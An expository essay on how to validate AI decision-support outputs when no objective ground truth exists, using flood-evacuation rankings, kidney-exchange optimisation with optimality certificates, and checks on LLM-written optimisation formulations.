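# Validating AI decision support when there is no objective ground truth

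## Decision support, validation and ground truth

A decision support system is software that helps a person choose between courses of action. Engineers have built such systems since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Early systems relied on elaborate decision trees and hand-written rules, but developers now train many systems on data instead. Armies use them to sort intelligence and to propose and rank plans, and hospitals use them in diagnosis and treatment. Validating such a system means finding out whether its advice is good enough for how people use it. This is fairly easy when someone can look up the right answer afterwards, but much advice has no right answer, or has one that nobody can find out.

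A flood relief coordinator might ask an AI system for the fastest truck routes from a depot to eight shelters, and for the order in which to evacuate four districts. The coordinator can score each route plan by adding up the driving times, after ruling out any plan in which a truck crosses a flooded bridge or carries more than it can hold. The plan with the lower total is better. There is no agreed score for the evacuation order. One district has the most people, another has a hospital, and the water will reach a third soonest. The system can give reasons for the order it returns, but two experienced coordinators with the same maps could put the districts in different orders without either having made a mistake.

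Both answers are decision-support outputs, meaning recommendations, rankings, scores or plans that an AI system gives to a person who then decides. In American medicine, the person's role helps determine whether the software is legally a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, sets out the conditions under which it is not. One condition is that the developer must intend the doctor or nurse to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation. This review works only if the doctor or nurse has something to check the recommendation against.

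Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that an output meets its stated specification, from validation, which checks that the output and the specification serve the purpose people use them for. Suppose a relief coordinator asks an AI system for the delivery routes with the lowest total driving time, and the routes it finds reach the shelter with the least drinking water last. The plan passes verification because it meets the specification, but it fails validation because the specification omits how urgently each shelter needs water.

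Ground truth, in the strict sense, is a fact, independent of the system and its judges, that settles whether an output is right or wrong. People who build machine-learning tools use the term more loosely, for whatever labels they train and test on. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of a hiring tool that learns from past applicants, whom somebody had to label "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". The article's researchers spent 11 months watching managers at a large health care organisation pilot five AI tools. Each tool came with impressive performance figures, but several did extremely poorly in the pilots. The researchers advise buyers to look past the accuracy figure and find out where the labels came from.

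Medicine uses the more careful term "reference standard" for whatever stands in for ground truth, such as a biopsy or the majority view of an expert panel. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015) is the usual checklist for reporting studies that compare a diagnostic test with a reference standard. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended it to AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. An accuracy of 90% against a reference standard means that the system matched the standard nine times in ten, but how often the system was right depends on how good the standard is.

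### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this problem long before hospitals could buy AI tools. To test a program, they need a way to tell whether its output is correct, which they call a "test oracle". In 1982 Elaine Weyuker published *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, about programs that have no oracle or whose correct output is too hard to work out in practice. Many useful programs are of this kind because people wrote them to find answers they did not have. Weyuker pointed out that testers can still compare the output with that of a second program someone else wrote for the same job, and that they can often recognize an absurd result without knowing the correct one.

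Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, put the matter formally. An oracle D takes a record of a test (what went in, what came out) and returns true or false, though it may have no verdict for some tests. Ground truth G is an imaginary oracle that has a verdict for every test and always gives the right one. Two properties then describe how good a real oracle is:

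- D is sound if D(a) implies G(a): whatever the oracle accepts is in fact correct.
- D is complete if G(a) implies D(a): the oracle accepts everything that is correct.

For a program that squares numbers, the rule "output equals input times input" is a sound and complete oracle because it accepts all correct outputs and no others. Most oracles lack soundness or completeness, and Barr and colleagues remark that nobody can know the ground truth, G, except in the most trivial cases. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, the testing teacher Cem Kaner treats oracles as heuristics, useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision.

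An expert panel that marks an AI system's diagnoses is an oracle in this sense. It is sound if every diagnosis it approves is correct, and a fact about the patient determines whether each one is, even if no one ever learns that fact. The evacuation order fits this scheme badly, because if no fact makes one order of districts correct, there is no G, and calling the coordinator's verdict sound or unsound is meaningless. Barr and colleagues write that one could instead argue that human oracles are simply correct, in which case correctness "becomes a subjective human assessment". But then the coordinator can never be wrong, so being correct in this sense is little evidence that the coordinator's advice to others is good.

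Research on software testing has mostly addressed the easier cases, where an automatic oracle is available. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle came from. In 317, it came from a formal specification, and in 245 the testers derived it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between its outputs. Another 76 relied on obvious failures like crashes. Only 56, about 8%, dealt with cases where no automatic oracle is available, usually by asking a person and trying to reduce the time that person spends.

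### Five situations behind one phrase

Developers and critics of many AI tools say that "there is no ground truth". The phrase covers at least five situations, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes ground truth exists but becomes available only after a decision has to be made. ML-KEM is a US encryption standard designed to withstand future quantum computers. It now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Some of the data it protects must stay secret for decades. Whether ML-KEM will remain secure that long is a matter of fact, but engineers have to choose an encryption scheme before they can find out.

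In other cases, the missing fact is what would have happened under an option nobody took. In parts of the United States, a judge sees a computed risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. If the judge holds the defendant, no one can observe whether that person would have returned to court, and more data about the same defendant will not reveal this counterfactual outcome. Researchers can estimate average outcomes by studying similar defendants whom other judges released, or by running an experiment. This can help show whether the score improves decisions overall, but not whether a particular decision was right.

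A fact can also exist already but be hidden, or be too difficult or expensive to find. Clearview AI claims to hold about 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, and has offered its face recognition to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues note that the system's overall reliability remains unclear. Each match is right or wrong depending on whether the photograph and the profile show the same person, but confirming this in wartime may require finding someone on the other side of a front line. More data would solve this problem, though it would be difficult to collect, and even a modest sample of confirmed identities would be enough to estimate an error rate.

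Experts also disagree. Pathologists who examine the same borderline breast biopsy quite often differ over whether the cells are abnormal enough to count as atypical. Some of that disagreement is error, and some arises because the category has no sharp boundary. *Dealing with imperfections in validation data*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, makes the same point about the labels people produce for testing AI, which contain both clear mistakes and differences of interpretation in which both readings are justifiable. More data partly helps. Following patients for years can show which cells turn into cancer, but collecting more opinions on where "atypical" begins only measures the disagreement more precisely.

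Finally, the answer may depend on values, so the decision partly creates it. The US score for allocating donor lungs used to give a patient's risk of dying on the waiting list twice the weight of expected survival after the transplant. In March 2023 the transplant network introduced a score that, among other changes, weighs the two equally. Two patients could swap places in the queue even though neither patient's health had changed. Data can show how many people die under each weighting, and who they are, but not which weighting is correct. There was no right order until the network adopted a weighting, after which a computer could check the order against the score.

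People who say there is no ground truth may mean any of these situations, so it helps to ask which. A company that says this when the truth is only late or expensive to obtain may just not have followed up its cases. The opposite mistake is to keep gathering data in the hope that it will settle a question of values. A single output can also involve several of these situations. The evacuation order depends on a flood forecast that can be checked in the coming hours, on what would have happened in the districts that waited, and on how much weight the coordinator gives to patients who cannot walk.

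### Predictive and evaluative judgements

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein similarly distinguish predictive from evaluative judgements. A predictive judgement, such as a doctor's prognosis or a guess at how long a new chief executive will last, aims at a true value, even if nobody ever observes it. An evaluative judgement, such as the sentence for a crime or the grade for an essay, has no true value in the same sense. It depends partly on what the judge cares about and how the judge trades one good against another.

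Kahneman and his co-authors use the term noise for unwanted variation in judgements, including evaluative ones. For example, if two people with the same record commit the same crime, and one gets two years in prison and the other ten, something has gone wrong, even though no one can name the true sentence. A researcher can measure noise by giving the same case to several judges, so some testing is possible without ground truth.

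In practice, a single recommendation can contain both kinds of judgement. "Evacuate the hospital district first" contains a forecast, that the road to the hospital will flood by midnight, and a priority, that patients who cannot move themselves come before a larger number who can. The coordinator can check the forecast against the gauges, but the priority has to come from the law, the emergency plan or the coordinator's own conscience.

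People who disagree about a recommendation may be uncertain about the facts, or they may want different things. A rough test is to ask whether they would still disagree if they all accepted the same forecast. Two officials may rank the districts differently only because one trusts the river authority's model and the other trusts the weather service. A better gauge upstream would resolve their disagreement, so more data can reduce disagreement even when the judgement itself is evaluative. But if one official wants to save the most lives and the other wants to protect those least able to protect themselves, they may disagree just as much after the gauge is improved.

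The test is harder to apply than it looks because people use factual claims to argue for their aims. An official who wants the road to the hospital cleared first has a motive to believe the worse forecast for that road. An AI system can also hide a priority when its developers choose how heavily to weigh one kind of error against another and the user sees only a score.

### A case with both kinds of question

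The checkable and uncheckable parts can be closely mixed. For example, at the end of November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an unreleased version of its Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods based on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. One paper described a new attack for quantum computers, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention…* that Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication.

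The mathematics had as good a source of ground truth as exists, because Anthropic supplied versions of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. Martin reports that AI models made that comparison.

This is again the gap between verification and validation. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog on computer-checked mathematics, illustrates it with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless author can write that in Lean, and the computer will accept it as a well-formed statement. But the statement is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would be noticed because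 no one could prove the statement, but other errors are harder to detect. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have thought so.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, assessed what the attack meant for encryption in use and published its view on the day the papers came out. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) begins with claims that others can check by calculation. The attack works on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption faster. For a fixed number of structures of size n, its running time grows roughly as n^O(log n). That is far slower growth than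 cryptographers had believed, so increasing n adds much less security than they thought. But the two US standards concerned, ML-KEM and ML-DSA (which handles digital signatures), keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more structures. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is infeasible and far more than already known attacks need.

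The panel's members think it is reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but they leave open whether any improvement will make the real standards easier to break. It will take time to find out, and no proof checker can help answer that question today.

CIRG went further still, advising organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption, to choose the highest security level each application can support, and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. Other experts looked at the same papers and emphasised different things. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, told organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys hastily is more likely to expose data than the new attack is. Two days later NIST (2026), the US agency that sets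 the standards, said it remained confident in them and urged organisations that had not yet adopted them to do so faster.

These pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. Ryan was writing for people who had already switched, and NIST mainly for people who had not. The facts also changed in between. On 2 December the US government announced separate weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) had found them while testing unreleased models, and the two companies describe them as unrelated to the lattice papers. Anyone scoring the experts against one another would first have to establish which question each was answering, and on what day.

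The panel urged standards bodies to approve more encryption systems of diverse design, "even at some cost in efficiency", a recommendation that would remain a judgement even if everyone had the same facts. Every user would put up with slightly slower encryption every day in exchange for protection against a break that may never come. The spare systems will seem worthwhile if someone defeats ML-KEM in 2035 and may seem like wasted effort if nobody ever does, but a standards body couldn't learn from either outcome how much speed it should have given up in 2026.

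## Optimisation: checking a plan against a stated objective

A relief coordinator who asks for the fastest truck routes has set an optimisation task. Such a task has a stated objective and constraints, so anyone can score a proposed solution. Staff rosters, factory schedules and delivery rounds often take this form. The coordinator can test a plan without knowing how the AI system found it or what the best plan is, by checking whether it obeys the constraints, what it scores, and how far that score can be from the best possible.

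A plan is feasible if it obeys every constraint. A short program can check whether the truck routes are feasible and calculate their total driving time, so the coordinator does not have to rely on the figure the AI system reported.

Finding out how close the plan is to the best one is harder, because that depends on plans nobody has looked at. The coordinator needs a bound, a figure that no feasible plan can beat. The difference between a plan's score and the bound is the optimality gap. If the routes take 10.5 hours and someone has proved that no plan takes less than 10, the gap is half an hour, and further searching can save at most that much. It may save less, because the best plan might take 10.4 hours. If the gap is zero, the plan is optimal.

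### A certificate for six pairs

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to give one but is not a medical match. Kidney exchange schemes let such patients trade donors. In a two-way exchange, the donor in each pair gives a kidney to the patient in the other. In a three-way exchange, three pairs form a ring, and each donor gives a kidney to the patient in the next pair. Surgeons do all the transplants in an exchange at the same time so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

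Suppose six pairs, A to F, have joined a scheme, and medical tests leave four possible exchanges: {A,B}, {B,C}, {C,D,E} and {D,E,F}. No pair can take part in more than one exchange, and the objective is to arrange as many transplants as possible. An AI system proposes {A,B} and {C,D,E}. No pair appears twice, so the plan is feasible, and it gives 2 + 3 = 5 transplants.

There are only six patients, so 6 transplants is an upper bound, which leaves a gap of one between the bound and this plan. But every exchange uses either B, for 2 transplants, or D, for 3, and a plan can use each only once, so no plan can exceed 5. This argument is a certificate, extra information that lets anyone confirm that a solution is optimal without trusting the program that found it.

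For larger problems, mathematicians generalise this argument with prices. Give each pair v a price y(v) of zero or more, so that the prices in every exchange add up to at least the number of transplants it provides. Write w(c) for the number of transplants in exchange c, and let x(c) be 1 if the plan includes that exchange and 0 if it does not. Then:

Σ w(c)·x(c) ≤ Σ x(c)·(total price of the pairs in c) ≤ Σ y(v)

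The first step follows from how the prices were chosen. The second holds because no pair takes part twice, so each price counts at most once. The number of transplants therefore cannot exceed the sum of the prices. In the example, B has a price of 2, D has a price of 3 and the others have a price of 0, so the sum is again 5.

Prices alone do not always close the gap. If any two of three pairs can swap, but all three cannot exchange in a ring, every plan contains at most one swap, which gives 2 transplants. Yet the lowest prices that meet the condition are 1 for each pair, which gives a bound of 3. A solver, the program that searches for the optimum, then splits the problem into cases and finds a bound for each, which can take a long time. Even finding the largest number of transplants is NP-hard once three-way exchanges are possible, as Delorme, García and colleagues (2023) note in *New Algorithms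 for Hierarchical Optimization in Kidney Exchange Programs*. This means that no known method is fast on every large case. A solver that stops early can still report its best plan and the gap, so the user knows the most a longer search could gain.

### Which patient goes without

Three plans reach 5 transplants in the six-pair example. {A,B} with {C,D,E} leaves out F, {A,B} with {D,E,F} leaves out C, and {B,C} with {D,E,F} leaves out A. The same certificate proves that all three are optimal. A solver with no other instructions will return one of them, and which one may depend on the order in which someone entered the pairs. The number of transplants gives no reason to prefer one of these patients to another, so choosing between them is a judgement call.

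Such ties are common. Delorme and colleagues found that a pool of 50 patients, with three donors who had no patient of their own, could have over 1,000 plans with the maximum number of transplants. With 100 patients and five such donors, there could be more than 100,000.

The UK scheme narrows the choice with a ranked series of objectives. Manlove and O'Malley, in *Paired and altruistic kidney donation in the UK*, showed how to express them as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers (here, 1 if an exchange goes ahead and 0 if not). NHS Blood and Transplant has used the resulting software since July 2008. The solver finds the best possible value for the first objective and adds a constraint that the plan must keep that value. It then optimises the second objective among the plans that remain, and so on down the list. Spain and the Netherlands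 use the same procedure with different lists, which Delorme and colleagues set out:

| Rank | UK | Spain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most "effective" two-way exchanges | Most transplants | Most transplants |
| 2 | Most transplants | Most separate exchanges | Most transplants within the same blood group |
| 3 | Fewest three-way exchanges | Most backup links | Priority for hard-to-match patients |
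| 4 | Most backup links | Most highly sensitised (hard-to-match) patients | Smallest size for the largest exchange |
| 5 | Highest total score | Highest total score | Most transplant centres within one exchange |
| 6 | | | Longest-waiting patient |

An "effective" two-way exchange is either an ordinary two-way exchange or a three-way exchange in which two of the pairs could still swap if the third dropped out. In the six-pair example, each of the three best plans (A, C and F) has one two-way exchange and one three-way exchange with no such fallback. The plans therefore tie on the UK's first three objectives, and only backup links and scores could separate them.

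Someone still has to decide what goes into the scores. According to *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), committees usually do this, often in an opaque and ad hoc way. Freedman and colleagues turned to the public instead. They began by asking 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient characteristics that a kidney policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the most common answer for what to consider (80 responses, against 10 that opposed it), followed by health-related behaviour (53 against 5) and general health (44 against 9). The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

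The researchers then reduced each characteristic to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people each chose which patient in each of the 28 pairs should receive a single kidney. They chose the young, healthy light drinker in 94% of that profile's comparisons, and the old heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4%.

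The researchers used these choices to estimate a score for each profile with the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose profile i over profile j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). They set the top profile's score at 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the bottom profile scored 0.003. The scores measure how reliably people prefer one profile to another. Freedman and colleagues point out that the scores do not mean people think saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second. The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties, after the solver had found the maximum number of transplants.

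The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years each. The solver matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the scores, but with them it matched the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The researchers then replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. The results barely changed, so the order of the profiles mattered much more than the exact weights.

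The six-pair example helps explain this. Each of the three best plans leaves out one patient (A, C or F), so the plan with the highest total score leaves out whichever of them scores lowest. Any weights that put the patients in the same order give the same result. Exact weights can matter when the choice is between treating two patients and treating two others. With the survey scores, treating the top and bottom profiles gives a higher total than treating the second and third (1.003 against 0.339), but with the nearly equal scores it gives a lower one (1.993 against 1.997). Presumably such ties rarely affected the simulations.

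Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights. They would involve patients, donors and surgeons, and let whoever sets the priorities consult experts, for example on the prognosis after skin cancer. That advice might change some people's answers. But a survey of any size only measures what people prefer, and a patient who loses a place because of age could reasonably ask why that preference should count.

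### An optimal plan for the wrong objective

Once someone has fixed the objective, the constraints and the data, an optimisation task has a ground truth, unlike a judgement call, because whether a plan is optimal is then a mathematical fact. But a certificate of optimality does not show that the objective was a good one.

Suppose six other pairs, G to L, have three possible exchanges: {G,H,I}, {J,K,L} and {I,J}. No two pairs within either three-way exchange can swap by themselves. The Spanish and Dutch lists select the two three-way exchanges, which together give 6 transplants. The UK list selects {I,J}, which gives only 2, because that plan has one effective two-way exchange and the other has none. This is an extreme case, but Delorme and colleagues confirm that the UK's first objective can reduce the number of transplants. They expect the UK to drop that objective if the scheme begins to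 allow longer chains of donations.

One reason to favour short exchanges is that planned transplants often fall through. Suppose each transplant passes its final medical checks with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure cancels the whole exchange. A two-way exchange then gives 2p² transplants on average and a three-way exchange gives 3p³, so the two-way exchange is better if p is below two thirds. In the example with G to L, the averages are 2p² and 6p³, so the UK's choice is better only if p is below one third.

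A planner who maximises planned transplants and one who maximises expected transplants can therefore reach different plans, each with a valid certificate of optimality. Part of their disagreement is about how often planned transplants go ahead, which they can check in the scheme's records. They would still have to judge how many expected transplants it is worth giving up to help a patient who may never find another match.

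Constraints need the same scrutiny. Manlove and O'Malley found that allowing four-way exchanges would probably lead to a significant number of additional transplants in the UK. A solver limited to exchanges of up to three pairs will report a gap of zero even if four-way exchanges would allow more transplants. The limit may still be sensible, because a four-way exchange requires eight operations at once, four on donors and four on patients, and hospitals have to decide whether they can manage that.

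### When an AI system writes the problem

Until recently, a specialist turned a client's description of a problem into a formulation, meaning the variables, constraints and objective that a solver needs. Language models can now write the formulation from a description in ordinary words. The solver then finds a true optimum for that formulation, but the formulation may not match the client's problem.

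Suppose that, in the first six-pair example, the AI system omits the rule that pair C can take part only once. The solver can then return {B,C} with {C,D,E}, a plan in which C's donor gives two kidneys. This plan scores 5, which is also the correct maximum, and the certificate that relies on B and D still holds. Anyone who compared only the score with an answer key would mark the formulation correct.

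Many tests of AI-written formulations make just this comparison. A program that runs without errors is even weaker evidence. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports a test of DeepSeek-V3.2 on problems that combine several requirements. The solver found a feasible answer for 91.1% of the model's programs, but only 0.5% of the formulations were correct. *OptArgus* (2026) lists dozens of types of mistake, which can be subtle, including maximising what the client wanted to minimise, treating a strict rule as a preference (or the reverse), and misreading the weights on competing goals.

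*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) tests formulations by turning them into small, concrete questions. For each constraint, the solver produces one case inside the limit, one exactly on it and one beyond it. A language model then reads the original description and answers whether each case is acceptable. In a timber company example, a faulty formulation divides the storage capacity by 10,000, so that stock cannot exceed 20 units. The solver produces stocks of 19, 20 and 21. A language model can easily tell from the description that all three are acceptable, and its answer about 21 contradicts the formulation. *VERISIMPL* also hides one value at a time in the solver's optimal solution and has the language model work it out from the rest. This can reveal a faulty objective, such as one that charges for the same storage several times.

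VeriSimpl generates up to ten formulations and keeps the one that does best on these checks. Across four sets of test problems, it averaged 65.5% correct answers with GPT-4o, compared with 56.6% for GPT-4o without the checks. With DeepSeek's R1, it averaged 72.8%, compared with 62.5%. The checks also help users decide which answers to trust. When a formulation passed all of them, the answer was correct 91.5% of the time with GPT-4o and 78.5% with R1. But only 34.2% of the correct answers with GPT-4o and 23.0% with R1 passed every check, so people would still have to inspect most of them.

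The remaining errors are the hardest to catch this way. In one, the language model misread "start time" in a shift-scheduling problem in the same way when it wrote the formulation and when it answered the questions. The questions also don't cover requirements that the formulation leaves out, because the solver builds them from the formulation.

In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to catch omissions by having one language model describe the finished formulation in words and another compare this description with the structure of the original problem. Two more models put the solver's solution into plain language and look for absurdities. In one test, a warehouse that the plan had closed was still supplying 90 units to a customer, which revealed that the formulation did not require a warehouse to be open before it could be used.

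Opt-Verifier, built on the small model GPT-4o-mini, averaged 64.3% correct answers across five sets of problems, about twice the 32.7% the same model achieved with a simple prompt. On industrial problems it reached only 45%. It was worse at catching errors in constraints than in the objective. The backward translation caught 67% of constraint errors and 89% of objective errors, while the plain-language check caught 79% and 94%.

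A later outside test of Opt-Verifier was less favourable. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can prove whether a written formulation and its code allow the same plans and rank them in the same order. Opt-Verifier's structural check flagged 86.9% of the cases in which the two disagreed, but also 58.2% of those in which they matched. Some of these extra flags may have been justified, because a formulation and its code can match and still both misstate the task. This happened often with *ORSMT*'s own repair method, which raised the share of matching outputs from 43.2% to 88.2%, although only 40.2% of outputs had the correct answer. The language models were small or old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the gap between matching and correct outputs shows that verifying code against a formulation does not validate the formulation.

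Optimisation theory offers tests that do not need a second language model to judge the formulation. For example, a larger budget should never make the best plan worse, and a company with no orders should not have to spend anything on filling them. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, change the numbers in a problem, solve it again and look for violations of such rules. In their tests, the method flagged none of the correct formulations and caught 56.1% of the main types of error. It can miss a constraint that does not affect the solution in any trial, or a single cost entered in the wrong unit. It also requires knowing what each number in the description means. When a language model supplied those meanings, only 23.2% of the flags on formulations with the correct optimal value identified real defects, and many of the others came from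 the model's misreadings.

Newer language models can take on whole projects. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven recent models 31 tasks from commercial projects worth $3.68 million in total. The models could question a simulated client. A hidden program then checked each plan against the client's requirements and compared its score with that of the expert solution the client had accepted. The best model, Grok 4.6, produced feasible solutions 88.39% of the time, and the weakest 45.16%. Feasible solutions were about as good as the experts', averaging between 96.9% and 101.0% of the expert standard. For nine of the eleven models, the largest category of errors was in understanding or formulating the problem rather than in writing and delivering the program.

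A correct formulation can also contain the wrong numbers, and a solver cannot detect, for example, that last year's demand has been entered as this year's. In *NLData2Opt*, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models separate tables of data, some with irrelevant columns, and sometimes required them to calculate a figure or forecast it from past values. When the models had to calculate a figure, such as profit from revenue and expenses, 42% of the programs ran but only 8% reached exactly the right optimum.

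### Automatic checks and human review

For these tasks, a program should check every solution, and people should review the objective, the constraints and the data. The program can quickly test feasibility and recompute the score, and it should report the optimality gap with each plan. Its rules should come from the original requirements, because rules taken from the AI system's formulation would repeat any mistake in it. In the six-pair example, a separate check that no pair appears twice would have rejected the plan that used C in two exchanges.

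Human reviewers should ask whether the objective measures what they want, whether each strict rule is really strict, and whether the data are current and in the right units. They do not need to repeat the arithmetic, but they do have to look for what is missing. *TACIT* (2026) notes that a formulation cannot easily reflect a requirement that the client never wrote down. Clients often notice such a requirement only when they see a plan that breaks it, so it helps to show them some plans and ask what is wrong with each.

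Tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that a client should review the formulation again once there is a plan to look at. The language models asked between 86.7% and 98.3% of their questions before they had written any code for the solver, and at most 37% of these early questions led to a confirmed fix. Later questions were rare but could be more productive. When one model had a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks, 71% of its questions led to a fix, though these were a small share of all the questions it asked.

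Explanations can help reviewers at that stage. The University of Surrey's *We trust AI with life and death decisions* describes a method that trains a second model on an optimiser's decisions and explains in plain language which limits and trade-offs led to them. An operator might learn that a delivery drone left a valuable package behind to save its battery. Reviewers can also remove a constraint and solve the problem again to see how much the objective improves. For a kidney scheme, this would show how many transplants the limit on exchange size prevents, and the hospitals could weigh that number against the difficulty of running eight operations at once.

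One careful review can cover many runs, as long as the rules and the kind of data stay the same. If several plans tie for the best score, the program should report the tie instead of presenting one plan as the answer. The people responsible for a kidney scheme can then agree on a tie-breaking rule in advance, before they know whether A, C or F will miss out on a transplant as a result.

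## Rankings: what can be checked without a right answer

Nobody can score the order in which to evacuate four flooded districts by adding up driving times, but a relief coordinator can still find mistakes in it. Suppose emergency staff score each district from 0 to 10 on three criteria, where a higher score is a stronger reason to go there early:

| District | People at risk | How soon the water comes | Ease of evacuation |
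|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| East | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| South | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| West | 4 | 4 | 5 |

West is a dominated option, meaning that some other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. North, for example, has more people at risk than West and the same scores for water and ease of evacuation. If an AI system puts West first, the coordinator can tell that the ranking is wrong without knowing which district should be first.

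East and South also dominate West, so West has to come last. Only six of the 24 possible orders of the four districts put West last. The coordinator can therefore reject the other 18 but has no grounds yet for choosing among those six.

This check depends on the table being complete and accurate. If West has a hospital and the table has no column for hospitals, an AI system that ranks West first may be using information the staff left out, so the coordinator should ask for its reasons before correcting it. Errors in the scores can also change which options dominate. North and West tie on two criteria, so North stops dominating West if its true score for ease of evacuation is 4. South beats West by at least two points on every criterion, and would still dominate it if every score were wrong by one point. Dominance also becomes rarer as staff add criteria, because a weak option has more chances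 to beat a stronger one on at least one of them.

### Changing the weights

The usual way to get a full ranking is to give each criterion a weight, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. With weights that sum to 1, the districts score as follows:

| Weights (people / water / ease) | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
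| 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 4.2 |

South, North and East each come first under one set of weights. A sensitivity analysis shows how far the weights have to move before the order changes. Suppose the coordinator varies one weight and splits the rest equally between the other two criteria. South leads at equal weights, but North overtakes it once the weight on people passes about 0.45, and East overtakes it once the weight on water passes 0.40. Equal weights are about 0.33 each, so raising the weight on water by about 0.07 is enough to bring East level with South.

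A program could also try every possible set of weights. South would come first in about 40% of them, East in 33% and North in 27%. These percentages measure how much of the range of weights favours each district, not the chance that it is the right choice.

The coordinator can also work backwards from a ranking to the weights behind it. Each of the six orders that put West last comes from a different set of weights. If an AI system adds up weighted scores and ranks South third, it must have given ease of evacuation a weight below 0.21. That would be a mistake if the emergency plan tells crews to start where they can move people fastest.

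Armies use similar tables to compare plans, and staff sometimes give the extra weight to the wrong criterion. In Army Chemical Review (2016), a journal of the US Army's Chemical Corps, Captain Jonathan Schropfer calls this a common mistake. In one example, plan A ranks first on the more important of two criteria and second on the other, while plan B does the reverse. The ranks are added, and the plan with the lower total wins. Doubling the ranks for the more important criterion gives A 4 points and B 5, so A wins. Doubling the ranks for the other criterion gives A 5 and B 4, so B wins. Anyone who knows which criterion the commander cares about more can catch this error, even without an opinion on which plan is better.

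### Rules for people who cannot agree on weights

Maximin is a cautious rule that avoids choosing weights. It picks the option whose worst score is highest. South's worst score is 6, East's is 5, and North's and West's are both 4, so maximin picks South. South's weighted score is at least 6 under any weights, while North's can fall to 4.

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret on a criterion is the gap between its score and the best score in that column. North has no regret on people, 5 on water and 3 on ease, so its largest regret is 5. East's largest is 4, South's is 3 and West's is 5, so the rule again picks South.

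Both rules rate North and West equally, although North dominates West, so it makes sense to remove dominated options before applying either rule. Their agreement on South does not prove that South should come first, because both rules favour options without a bad score. That preference suits a coordinator who has to answer to several groups with different priorities, but one who has already decided to reach the most people first has no reason to follow either rule.

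### When only the order is known

All these calculations except the dominance check depend on the size of the scores, not just their order. The hours until the water arrives are a fact, but someone had to decide how to turn them into a score from 0 to 10. Suppose another team looks at the same forecast and gives North, East, South and West scores of 3, 9, 4 and 3 for water, instead of 4, 9, 6 and 4. The two teams agree on the order in which the water will reach the districts, but with the new scores East comes first under equal weights, maximin and minimax regret. West is still last, because dominance depends only on the order within each column.

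In *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, the dermatologists Sengupta and Panda (2026) argue that doctors are often in this position. A patient may know that avoiding a stroke matters more than avoiding a daily pill, but not how many times more. On a pain scale, the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 7 to 8. Patients also form many of their preferences about outcomes they have never experienced while talking with the doctor, so they may give a different number next week. Many sets of numbers fit what the patient has said, and they can lead to different treatment choices. Sengupta and Panda conclude that software for such choices should rely on rankings by default.

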